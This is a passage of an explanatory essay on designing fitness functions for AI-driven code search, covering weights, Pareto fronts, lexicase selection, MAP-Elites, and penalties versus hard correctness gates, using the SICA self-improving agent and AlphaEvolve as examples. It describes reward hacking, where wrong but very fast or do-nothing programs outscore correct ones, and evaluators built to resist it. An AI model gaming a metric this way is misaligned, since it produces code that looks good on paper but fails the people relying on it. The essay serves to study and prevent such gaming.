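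The limits seem to have affected the run. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* notes that the five-minute limit may have lowered the starting agent's benchmark results, especially on long tasks such as those in SWE-bench. It attributes much of the early improvement to features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper, which ordinary SWE-bench results would reflect less. Part of the rise on SWE-bench from 17% to 53% may therefore be adaptation to the time limit.

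### Where weights come from

The most direct method is to state the exchange rates and calculate the weights from them. Time is fairly easy to price because wages give a starting point, but errors are harder. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They take an average payout of $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and two thirds of lawsuits result from a real error. That gives one such lawsuit for every 1,500 errors, or about $333 per error.

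The same passage first puts the price of an error at about $1,000, three times as much, so even a worked estimate leaves plenty of room for argument. The calculation counts only what an error costs the defendant, so it ignores harm to a patient who never sues. An advantage of writing the price down is that anyone who disagrees can point to the exact step they dispute.

A second method infers the exchange rates from choices. The logistic regression on experts' choices, which Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends for goals with no obvious formula, can also set weights for quantities that are already measured. If agents A and B differ in score and cost, the fitted model has the form

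probability that an expert prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

z = a × (A's score − B's score) − b × (A's cost − B's cost)

where the regression finds the values of a and b that best match the recorded choices. Suppose it gives a = 0.10 per percentage point and b = 0.50 per dollar. If A scores 10 points higher at the same cost, z is 1 and the model expects 73% of experts to prefer it. If A also costs $2 more, z is 0 and the choice is even. The ratio a/b is the exchange rate, here $0.20 per point, the same as SICA's.

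Experts may find such choices easier than setting weights directly, but they can judge only the attributes they are shown. If every pair lists score and cost but omits readability, the regression can't estimate a weight for readability.

Trial runs are the third method. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may concentrate on one term that is easy to raise and ignore the others. It advises lowering that term's weight and expects that getting the weights right will take two or three trial runs. It also recommends scoring a few imagined outcomes beforehand. For SICA, including an agent that does nothing among those outcomes would have revealed the tie at 0.5 before the search began.

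Trial runs can correct a badly lopsided formula, but only if someone judges the results by a standard outside it. That person decides that the results neglect something and adjusts the weights until the results look better. The final weights then depend mostly on that person's judgement, which isn't stated in the formula.

### Weights and ranges

When asked directly, most people can say that accuracy matters most, then speed, then cost, and they may add that accuracy matters twice as much as speed. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney has long warned against weights obtained this way, because a statement about importance has no clear meaning until someone says how much accuracy and how much speed. Nearly everyone would wait an extra second for 20 more points of accuracy, but few would wait an extra hour for a tenth of a point. Keeney defines a value trade-off as how much gain on one objective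 makes up for a given loss on another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes 12 mistakes that people make with these trade-offs.

SICA's weight of 0.25 on cost means nothing without the $10 limit that cost is measured against. If the three weights stayed the same, a $5 limit would make each dollar count twice as much, and a $100 limit would make it count a tenth as much. At $100, iteration 14 would overtake iteration 12, by 0.707 to 0.706.

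People seem to readily overlook an attribute's range when they weight it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on whether people give an attribute more weight when its possible outcomes cover a wider range, as the standard theory requires. When participants rated importance directly, the range made no difference to their weights. They adjusted more for range when asked to make trade-offs or to judge "swings" from one end of a range to the other, but still less than the theory requires.

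In swing weighting, a team compares the value of improving each measure from its actual worst to its actual best. Among SICA's 16 agents, the mean score ranged from about 49% to 63%, cost from $2.70 down to $1.58, and time from 151.4 seconds down to 103.9. Suppose a team gives the full improvement in score 100 points of value, in time 40, and in cost 20. Dividing these points by each range shows that one percentage point of score is worth as much as saving about $0.39 or 8.2 seconds. Score counts for more under these weights than under SICA's, but iteration 12 still beats iteration 14.

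### Sensitivity analysis

Nobody can justify a weight to two decimal places, so it is more useful to know how far the weight can move before a different option ranks first. Sensitivity analysis shows this by recalculating the ranking over a range of plausible weights. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats this as a main benefit of scoring options on several criteria, because experts and decision-makers can see whether their preferred option still ranks first under different assumptions.

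The next table does this for the three SICA agents, again with the remaining weight split equally between cost and time.

| Score weight | Iteration 12 | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.701 | 0.672 | 0.697 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.678 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.660 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 15 |

Iteration 15 beats iteration 12 whenever the score weight is above about 0.37, so a team choosing between 0.5 and 0.7 would get the same winner either way. One of these two agents would still win if the table included all 16. Iteration 14 can't win with any positive weights, because iteration 15 has a higher mean score, a lower cost and a shorter time.

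Zellinger and Thomson also recommend such tables when the prices are uncertain, and observe that the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices. On hard mathematics problems, they compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that answer more directly. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per error. These thresholds are specific to six models available in 2025, but they show that a decision may not need precise prices. A hospital would get the same answer whether it put the cost of an error at $100, $1,000 or anything in between.

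The approximate utilities of iterations 12 and 14 differ by only 0.013, or about 2.6 points of score. Their nine-point gap on SWE-bench amounts to four or five of the 50 tasks. At margins this small, measurement noise could change the ranking as easily as a new weight could.

### Terms that have no weight

Explicit weights make the trade-offs between listed terms easy to challenge. A critic of SICA can say that $20 is too little for a failed problem, or that waiting doesn't cost $120 an hour when an agent runs overnight, and can then calculate what follows. Nothing in the formula prompts the same discussion about a quality that it leaves out, although the search would sacrifice any amount of that quality to save a fraction of a cent. (A theorem described later in this account of fitness functions says what can happen to omitted qualities under strong optimisation.)

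People often don't notice what they have left out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked every relevant item on a master list of 28 objectives and matched the ticked items to their own lists. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 items, but only 6.0 of those had been on the student's own list. 71% of the students had left out at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one.

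A ready-made list probably encourages people to tick things they care little about, which would inflate the total. This effect explains the rankings less well, since the students chose their top objectives after seeing the whole list. Choosing a school is also very different from writing an evaluator. But the students knew the decision first-hand, and there is no obvious reason why engineers would be better at listing what they want from a program.

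SICA's formula leaves out how good an agent is at writing its successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well an agent's own score predicts this ability, using 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Polyglot, another set of coding problems. They scored agents on task success alone, without the cost and time terms. For each agent in a finished run, they compared its score with the best score among its descendants. For SICA's selection rule, the correlation was 0.444 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.274 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

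Wang and colleagues then rated agents by the pooled test results of their whole line of descent, which raised the correlations to 0.778 and 0.626. This rating has a built-in advantage because it uses evidence from descendants to predict how good descendants get, although the researchers excluded the branch containing the best descendant. Their method's final agent also outperformed SICA's, solving 30.5% of the Polyglot problems compared with 25.4%. The SWE-bench comparison, 56.7% to 50.0%, is less informative because SICA's run broke down after 360 of its 800 planned evaluations.

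Adjusting the weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 could not have supplied that missing information. Safety also needs its own measurement. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* points out that its benchmark set could include safety tests, so that each agent would have to be checked before it writes the next. Until someone adds those tests, changing the three existing weights can't make the score account for safety.

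### Choosing weights to suit a winner

A person who has already seen the results can also work backwards from a preferred candidate to a formula that selects it. SICA's published averages allow at least three outcomes among the 16 agents:

| What the score measures | Score weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four benchmarks | 0.3 | Iteration 12 |
| Mean of the four benchmarks | 0.5 | Iteration 15 |
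| SWE-bench only | 0.7 | Iteration 14 |

Each choice can reasonably be justified, so each formula would look like a neutral rule when published. The first suits a company that runs the agent thousands of times a day and has to watch its costs. The second is SICA's own formula. The third suits a team that cares mainly about repairing real software. It also puts one agent ahead of iteration 15, which no weighting of the original terms could do.

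Sensitivity analysis reveals some of this, because it shows when a small change in a weight would produce a different winner. It reveals less about the choice of what to measure, since a table that varies only the weights would never include the third row. Fixing the terms and weights before the search starts is a stronger safeguard, but trial runs weaken it. If a team adjusts its weights after each of three trial runs, an outsider who sees only the final weights can't tell whether the team was correcting a lopsided search or steering it towards a program it already liked.

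## Keeping several scores instead of one

SICA's formula merges success, cost and time into one number before the search compares agents. A search can instead keep the measurements separate and compare candidates without weights. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one, and the search discards only dominated candidates. Those that remain form the Pareto front. Of the three SICA agents compared earlier, iteration 15 dominates iteration 14 on mean score, cost and time, so the front consists of iterations 12 and 15.

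### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for accuracy and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on speed, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third candidate never has the highest sum, whatever the weighting. But a team that needs both accuracy and speed would pick it, because it is the only one that scores above 0 on both.

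On a plot of the two scores, candidates with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. As this line moves outwards, the last candidate it touches wins. The third candidate lies inside the line joining the other two, so the moving line always touches one of them later and the third candidate never wins. A candidate at (0.6, 0.6) would lie outside the joining line and would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

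In 1997 the applied mathematicians Indraneel Das and John Dennis gave a general geometric explanation of this limit. If a front bends inwards (is non-convex), no weights select the candidates in the bend. They also explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spread solutions, even on a front that bulges outwards. Each weighting selects the point where the front has a matching slope, and the slope rarely changes at a steady rate. For example, suppose the best accuracy available at speed x is 1 − x². With a weight of w on speed, the weighted sum is highest at x = w/(2(1 − w)), or at x = 1 if that is smaller.

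| Weight on speed | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two weightings give the same useless program, and none of the five gives a speed between 0.5 and 1. Getting evenly spaced speeds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would require weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, which nobody could choose without already knowing the shape of the front. So rerunning a search under a range of weights is an unreliable way to map the options.

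Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) note in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that non-linear formulas are more useful on non-convex fronts. One such formula takes the smaller of the two scores, which gives the three candidates 0, 0 and 0.4, so the balanced one wins. But it still reduces everything to one number, and the result depends on how someone scaled the two measurements.

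### Bounding one term, or ranking terms in strict order

Another method optimises one term and sets a limit on the rest. If speed must be at least 0.3, the candidates (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) qualify, and the second has the higher accuracy. Allmendinger and colleagues trace this method to 1971 work by Haimes and others. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* gives a retail example in which AlphaEvolve maximises the share of products in stock while keeping the inventory within a budget. Each budget yields one point on the front, so tracing the whole front takes several searches. Trying ten limits on one term takes ten searches, which rises to a hundred if a second term also has ten limits.

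A limit is often easier to justify than a weight, since a team may already have a storage budget or a promised response time. But it can be just as arbitrary. If the minimum speed is set at 0.3, the search rejects a candidate at 0.29 however accurate it is, and gives no extra credit for exceeding 0.3.

A strict order compares candidates on the most important term and uses the next term only to break ties. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* builds such an order into a sum by giving the tie-breaker a weight below 1. This works because the main score is the number of matches won, which is always a whole number and often ties. Two programs rarely have exactly the same accuracy, so under a strict order a program with an accuracy of 0.9501 beats one with 0.9500 even if it takes an hour longer to run. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) warns that a fixed order of priority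 can make a search miss solutions that its users would have preferred.

### Sorting candidates into fronts

A search that keeps the whole front needs some other way to decide which candidates survive when there are too many. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known method, NSGA-II. In each generation, NSGA-II pools the parents with an equal number of offspring and sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains every undominated candidate, the second contains those that are undominated once the first front is removed, and so on until every candidate is sorted. The algorithm then fills the next generation front by front, starting with the first.

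When a front has more candidates than there are places left, NSGA-II keeps those with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far a candidate is from its neighbours. For each term, it takes the gap between the scores on either side of the candidate's and divides it by the term's full range. The crowding distance is the sum of these results. Candidates with the lowest or highest score on any term get an infinite distance, so NSGA-II keeps them first.

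Suppose the pool contains the three candidates from before, a fourth at (0.8, 0.1) and a fifth at (0.3, 0.3), and the next generation has three places. The fifth is in the second front because (0.4, 0.4) dominates it. The other four are in the first front, so crowding distance decides which three survive. The two extremes have infinite crowding distance, (0.4, 0.4) has 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and (0.8, 0.1) has 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The search therefore drops (0.8, 0.1) and keeps (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum could select. It also chooses parents by front first and crowding distance second.

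*REMoH* (2025) uses a language model to write candidates, applies this kind of sorting to them, and returns a front of programs at the end of the run. *Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) argues that REMoH and a similar system struggle to recognise when differently written programs use the same logic. A front can then look varied even when most of its programs implement the same idea.

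### Lexicase selection

The methods so far compare candidates on a few broad measurements. Lexicase selection, which the computer scientist Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the result of every individual test. To choose a parent, it draws a test at random and keeps only the candidates with the best result on it. It then filters the survivors with another random test, and repeats this until one candidate is left or the tests run out. It uses a new random order of tests for each parent.

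In *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017), La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues work out the odds of selecting each of five programs based on four tests. They compare these with the odds under a tournament, which draws two programs at random and picks the one with the lower average error.

| Program | Errors on tests 1–4 | Average error | Chance under lexicase | Chance in a tournament |
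|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.50 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.50 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.00 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 2.50 | 21% | 28% |

Program 3 has the second-worst average but the best chance of being selected under lexicase, because it alone does best on test 3. It may contain the piece of code that the others lack. All five programs are on the Pareto front, so sorting by dominance would not separate them.

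Lexicase never selects program 2, although it ties for the lowest average. Program 2 is best only on test 2, where it ties with three others, and whichever test comes next eliminates it. La Cava and colleagues prove that lexicase selects only candidates on the front that are best, or tied for best, on at least one test. The compromise at (0.4, 0.4) would therefore never become a parent, just as under a weighted sum.

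Lexicase suits code with many pass-or-fail tests, and *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that it has outperformed tournament selection on standard suites of programming problems. It does badly with very few tests, since two tests allow at most two different error profiles among the parents. It also does badly when errors are continuous, because exact ties are rare and the first test usually decides which candidate is selected. La Cava and colleagues address the second problem by keeping candidates that are close enough to the best, with the margin set by how widely the population's errors vary on that test.

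Some recent optimisers apply a similar idea to language models. *GEPA* (2025) improves an AI system's prompts and picks parents according to how many tasks they lead on. *optimize_anything* (2026), which extends the method to code and other text, argues that a search on average scores soon stalls because an average hides which parts of a candidate are weak. Separate scores guide the search, but the version of GEPA in *AdaGEPA* (2026) returns the candidate with the highest average at the end of the run. La Cava and colleagues' experiments also use separate scores during the search and then return the candidate with the lowest average error.

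### Keeping the best of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that separates a candidate's performance from its other features. The user picks the features and divides each into intervals, which makes a grid. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random and modifies the candidate in it. It measures the new candidate's features to find its cell, and stores it there if the cell is empty or the occupant performs worse.

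*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) uses such a grid with AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that shorten prompts. The grid has 48 cells, defined by the complexity of the code and by how much the program compresses the text. Each program competes only with others of similar complexity and compression.

Unlike a Pareto front, the MAP-Elites grid can hold dominated candidates. If a simple program is better than a complex one in every way, the complex one still keeps its cell as long as it is the best of its kind. Keeping such candidates can help even a user who wants only the overall winner, because edits to a mediocre program can lead to programs that edits to the current leader would not reach. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often found a better overall winner than searches that pursued only performance, though they called their data preliminary. The method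 still needs a performance score within each cell, so if performance has several parts, someone has to combine them into one score.

### Several metrics in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve borrows from several of these methods. According to Google Cloud, when the evaluator returns several scores, the database keeps the best program for each metric, maintains a Pareto front across all of them, and draws parents from programs that do well on different metrics. Users can also have it draw parents directly from the front. The system still reports progress using one main score.

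Extra metrics may help even a team that cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues say that optimising several metrics often improves the result on the main one. They suggest that programs that score well on different metrics tend to have different structures, so a prompt that includes them gives the language model more varied ideas. They offer this as a guess and give no separate measurements for it.

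Google Cloud nevertheless advises users to consider starting with a single objective, because it is easier to understand and debug. It also reports that giving AlphaEvolve five separate benchmark scores can produce programs that overfit some of the benchmarks, and that giving it only the sum led to better generalisation to unseen ones. With separate scores, the search can keep a program that leads on one benchmark by exploiting its quirks, even if weak results on the others would give it a low sum.

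### Why many metrics weaken selection

Each added metric makes it harder for one candidate to dominate another. If the metrics are independent and ties don't occur, the first of two random candidates beats the second on all m metrics with probability 1/2^m, and the reverse is equally likely. The chance that either dominates is therefore 1/2^(m−1), which is 1 in 2 for two metrics, 1 in 16 for five, and 1 in 512 for ten.

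A similar argument gives the expected size of the front for a whole population. If 100 candidates are ranked from best to worst on the first of two metrics, the candidate in place k is undominated only if it has the best second score among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) gives a formula for more metrics.

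| Independent metrics | Undominated candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten metrics, NSGA-II would put nearly every candidate in the first front, so selection would depend mostly on crowding distance. Crowding distance favors candidates that differ from the others, regardless of quality. Real metrics such as accuracy and speed also often conflict, which makes fronts even larger. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, where a high score on one metric leaves less room for the others, 95 of 100 candidates are undominated with only six metrics, compared with about 59 if the scores were independent.

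Google Cloud advises using three to five metrics. With more, it warns, almost every program is undominated, and the search spends most of its time on parents that lead only on trivial or noisy metrics. The table suggests that even five may be too many. A team with more metrics can drop some or combine them, but combining them requires weights again. Google Cloud also suggests principal component analysis, a statistical method that merges measurements that vary together, but its weights reflect patterns in the data rather than the team's priorities.

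Rounding is a milder remedy. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces* (2020) gives the example of two candidates with five costs each, (450, 523, 651, 733, 869) and (453, 510, 621, 703, 870). The first is slightly better on two costs, so neither dominates. After division by 1,000 and rounding to two decimal places, those two costs tie, and the second candidate dominates. On problems with many objectives, rounding improved NSGA-II's results in 21 of 30 cases. Ignoring differences smaller than the timing error also makes sense for noisy measurements such as running time.

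### Who chooses from the front

The main argument for a front is that a team can wait to choose weights until it has real programs to compare. Iteration 15 of SICA scores four percentage points higher on average than iteration 12, but it costs $0.12 more and takes 10.6 seconds longer per problem, and a manager can decide whether the gain is worth it. If prices change, the team can choose again from the same front without another search. A front also keeps compromises like (0.4, 0.4) that a weighted sum would have discarded.

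Someone still has to choose a program, and that choice implies a trade-off between the scores. A team that takes iteration 15 has implicitly decided that four points are worth at least $0.12 and 10.6 seconds. The team can also favour a program it already liked, as it could by picking weights afterwards. The options become harder to view together as metrics are added, since an ordinary scatter plot shows at most three.

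An automated loop may have no person to choose a candidate from the Pareto front. SICA needs one agent to write the next version, so a rule has to pick that agent from the front at every step. GEPA counts the tasks on which each candidate leads, which gives every task the same weight, and NSGA-II's crowding distance favours candidates at the extremes of the front. These rules are also value judgements, and they are harder to notice than three weights in a formula.

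A front also keeps candidates that nobody wants. A program that exits at once, which SICA's formula would score at 0.5, costs nothing and takes no time to run. No working program can match it on both, so it stays on the front however good the others become, and NSGA-II gives it an infinite crowding distance because it is the cheapest. *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) measured a similar effect when NSGA-II evolved formulas for accuracy and small size. In an example run with a population of 500, formulas with a single element, the smallest possible size, always made up more than 30% of the population. Many were duplicates, which the algorithm kept because no formula of that size was more accurate.

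A MAP-Elites grid limits the harm from a program that scores well on speed or cost but does its task badly, because the program can occupy only one cell. To exclude it altogether, the evaluator must require every candidate to reach a minimum score or pass a correctness test before counting its speed and cost.

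## Penalties and hard gates

A fitness function can enforce a rule in two ways. A penalty subtracts points from a candidate that breaks the rule, usually more points for a worse breach. A hard gate is a test that a candidate must pass before any other term counts. The usual penalty formula is

F = score − w × violation

where the violation is zero for a candidate that obeys the rule, and w is the penalty weight.

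### When breaking the rule pays

A candidate that breaks a rule outranks one that follows it whenever its gain in score is larger than the penalty, w × violation. To prevent that, the penalty weight w has to be larger than the gain divided by the violation.

Suppose the score is the speed-up over the starting program and the violation is the share of tests failed. A correct program with a speed-up of 1.3 scores 1.3. A wrong program with a speed-up of 8 that fails 60% of the tests scores 8 − 0.6w, so it wins unless w is above (8 − 1.3)/0.6, or about 11.2. The table gives this threshold for some other wrong programs.

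| Speed-up of the wrong program | Tests failed | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 8× | 60% | 11.2 |
| 120× | 60% | 198 |
| 1,000× | 60% | 1,665 |
| 8× | 5% | 134 |

If speed-up has no upper limit, no fixed penalty weight for wrong output is safe, because a wrong program that is fast enough can always outweigh the penalty. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to speed up code for Nvidia's graphics chips, reports a median speed-up of 1.42× over 250 tasks and a maximum of 120×. A program that skips the work can appear even faster.

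The last row shows a different problem, using a hypothetical program that processes numbers in blocks of 64 and ignores any left over. It is 8 times as fast as the original and fails only one test in 20, the one whose input length isn't a multiple of 64. At w = 50, the program that fails 60% of the tests scores −22, but this block program scores 5.5 and beats the correct one. It shouldn't be shipped, but it is a very good starting point for further edits, since one more could handle the leftover numbers.

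Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve users that the search may find solutions that score higher by ignoring a penalised constraint. It advises them to raise the penalty's weight substantially and, if that fails, to state in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score. However, a larger weight only increases the gain needed to outweigh the penalty, and the added sentence, like any request in a prompt, doesn't change how solutions are ranked.

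### Capping the score or closing the gate

A cap limits how much a program can gain by breaking the rules. If the score stops rising at 4×, the 1,000× program scores 4 before the penalty, and a penalty weight above 4.5 puts it below the correct program. The block program still requires a weight above 54. With a cap of C and n tests, any weight above C × n puts every wrong program below every correct one, however slow the correct one is. For a cap of 4 and 20 tests, that means a weight above 80.

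The penalty for failing a single test therefore shrinks as the test suite grows. If the team later expands its suite to 1,000 tests, a program that fails one of them has a violation of only 0.001, and the weight would have to exceed 4,000. Using the number of failed tests as the violation, instead of the share, avoids this problem because any weight above 4 is then enough for a suite of any size.

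Taking the logarithm of the speed-up also helps, but it only slows the growth of the score. On a base-2 scale, a 1,000× speed-up counts as about 10, which lowers the threshold in the third row from 1,665 to 16. A higher speed-up would still raise the threshold.

A hard gate needs no weight. In *daVinci-kernel* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels (programs that run on graphics chips), the reward is

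R = C × (1 + speed-up + P)

where C stands for correctness and P is the share of total running time spent in the generated code. With C = 0 for a wrong program, the 1,000× program gets nothing, while the correct program at 1.3× gets at least 2.3.

A drawback of hard gates is that a program with one small bug scores no better than a program that fails every test. A one-character edit can therefore move a program from the top of the ranking to the bottom. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) lists hard correctness constraints among the reasons scores in such searches are irregular and discontinuous.

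### Other ways to treat a nearly correct candidate

Researchers in evolutionary computation have worked on this trade-off for decades, mostly on design problems where each candidate is a list of numbers. The next table applies their main methods to the block program and the correct program at 1.3×, without a cap.

| Method | Rule | Block program against the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | w never changes | Wins if w is below 134 |
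| Rising penalty | w grows with each round, here as 0.5 × the round number | Wins before round 268, loses after it |
| Adaptive penalty | w rises if the best recent candidates broke the rule and falls if they obeyed it | Wins and loses by turns |
| Outright rejection | The search discards every rule-breaker | Never becomes a parent |
| Feasibility rules | Obedient candidates beat rule-breakers; between two rule-breakers, the smaller violation wins | Loses, but beats programs that fail more tests |
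| Stochastic ranking | If either candidate breaks the rule, score decides 45% of the time and violation the rest | Wins 45% of direct comparisons |

For a fixed penalty, the standard advice is to set the weight just above the level at which candidates that break the rule stop outscoring those that follow it. Coello Coello (2002) explains in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* that the best solutions often lie right at the edge of what the rule allows, and a heavier penalty drives the search away from that edge too early. But nobody knows the right level in advance, since it depends on candidates that the search hasn't produced yet. The survey also reports an older finding that penalties work better when they measure the distance from compliance than when they count broken constraints. For code, the share of failed tests is a count,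 while STOKE's number of wrong bits is closer to a distance because it also reflects how wrong each output is.

*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) shows that penalty weights can be too small or too large, using the design of a welded beam under five constraints. Thirteen of 50 runs with a weight of 1 never found a design that met all the constraints. With large weights every run found one, but in most cases even the best result was more than 50% worse than the best known design. The first design to meet the constraints had such an advantage over the rest that its copies took over the population.

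A rising penalty is meant to let the search explore first and to enforce the rule later. Coello Coello reviews the schedule in the table, which was also tried with the weight squared. Squaring would make the block program start losing in round 24 instead of after round 268, so an arbitrary exponent determines how long the search can build on that program. Coello Coello reports that on other problems this schedule usually settled too early, either on a solution that broke the rules or on one that followed them but was far from the best.

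Runarsson and Yao (2000) explain in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* that a low early penalty pulls the search towards the solution that would be best without the rule, which helps only if the best permitted solution is nearby. This is unlikely to help with code, because the fastest program without a correctness rule does nothing and has little in common with a fast program that works.

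Adaptive penalties adjust the weight w using the search's own results. One version in Coello Coello's survey multiplies w by a constant if the best candidate broke the rule in each of the last few rounds, and divides it by a larger constant if the best candidate obeyed the rule in all of them. Suppose the constants are 2 and 3 and w starts at 100. The block program leads, so w doubles to 200. The correct program then leads, so w falls to 67 and the block program leads again. This keeps the search near the boundary between obeying and breaking the rule, where good solutions may be. But the run can stop while an incorrect program ranks first, so the final choice needs its own correctness check.

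Rejecting unacceptable solutions outright is simple and takes little computation. According to Coello Coello, it works only if acceptable solutions make up a fairly large, connected part of the search space, and it stalls if the first generation contains none. The second limitation matters less when speeding up existing code, since the search starts from a program that already works. It applies fully when nobody has a correct program yet.

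Deb's feasibility rules keep the ban on rule-breakers winning but still rank them among themselves. Turned round for a search that maximises, the formula is

F = score, if the candidate obeys every rule

F = worst score of any obedient candidate − violation, otherwise

The formula needs no weight because it never trades score against violation. On the welded beam problem, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best known design. The rules don't fully explain this result, because Deb had also changed how the search represented a design, from bit strings to real numbers. When the search used the rules with bit strings, no run came within 50% of the best known design.

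The rules later became one of the most popular methods in the field. *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) attributes this to their simplicity and names premature convergence as the main drawback. Once the population contains a few acceptable candidates, they beat every candidate that violates a constraint, and programs like the block program soon disappear.

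Stochastic ranking is designed to keep some programs that break the rule. It sorts the population with a variant of bubble sort. If two neighbours both obey the rule, the one with the better score ranks higher. Otherwise, a random draw decides whether to compare them on score or on violation. The size of a gain doesn't matter, so a wrong program with a 1,000× speedup has no better odds against a correct program slower than both than a wrong program with an 8× speedup.

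Runarsson and Yao tested this on 13 numerical problems with 30 runs each. Setting the probability of comparing on score to zero, which puts all rule-breakers last, gave worse results than setting it to 0.45 on six problems and about the same on the other seven. They suggest that rule-breakers help the search move between separate regions of acceptable solutions. At 0.475 many results improved further, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs found any acceptable solution.

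A more recent alternative, the ε-constrained method, treats violations up to a tolerance ε as zero and usually shrinks ε during the run. With ε at 0.1, the block program would be ranked on speed alone and win, but it would lose once ε fell below 0.05. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe very strong results on numerical benchmarks, but the best versions also use gradients to find which direction to change each number, and a failed software test provides no gradient.

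### The conflict in Google Cloud's guide

Google Cloud's page on choosing an optimisation target tells AlphaEvolve users to "keep correctness as a hard gate". A wrong candidate should get a failure score however fast or efficient it is, and the page calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending soft penalties even for hard constraints, based on how close a candidate is to satisfying them. For example, a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8. If the evaluator returned `None` instead, AlphaEvolve would ignore the program and lose the information that it was nearly right.

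The second page is also inconsistent. Its advice on correctness tests recommends returning the share of tests passed, but also describes a score of −10,000 or −100,000 as an effective penalty against reward hacking. A few lines earlier, the page says that AlphaEvolve ignores programs with such scores. A user who applies such a penalty to every failed test therefore loses the partial credit that the page recommends.

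A hard gate on correctness prevents speed from compensating for wrong answers. Partial credit gives the search a direction when most candidates fail, which matters most at the start of a hard task. The two conflict only if a single formula trades correctness against speed.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes an evaluator that avoids this trade. It first checks syntax and security without running the candidate's main code, and gives any failure a flat penalty such as −1,000,000,000,000. It then runs correctness tests on the remaining candidates and gives each one credit for the share it passes. It measures performance only for correct candidates.

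### Partial credit below the gate

A simple formula of this kind, with invented numbers, is:

- fitness = −10,000, if the candidate doesn't compile or breaks a security rule
- fitness = share of tests passed, if it fails any test
- fitness = 1 + speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 16, if it passes them all

| Candidate | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −10,000 |
| 1,000×, fails 60% of tests | 0.40 |
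| Block program: 8×, fails 5% | 0.95 |
| Correct, half the original speed | 1.50 |
| Correct, 1.3× | 2.30 |

Every correct program now outranks every wrong one, and the search can still distinguish the block program from a hopeless one. The cap is no longer needed to protect correctness, but it limits the effect of an abnormal timing. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's graphics chips, uses a similar reward: 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 more for correct output, and up to 1.5 more for speed, reached at a 4× speedup. The paper cites noisy timings as a reason for the cap and reports that its exact value made little difference.

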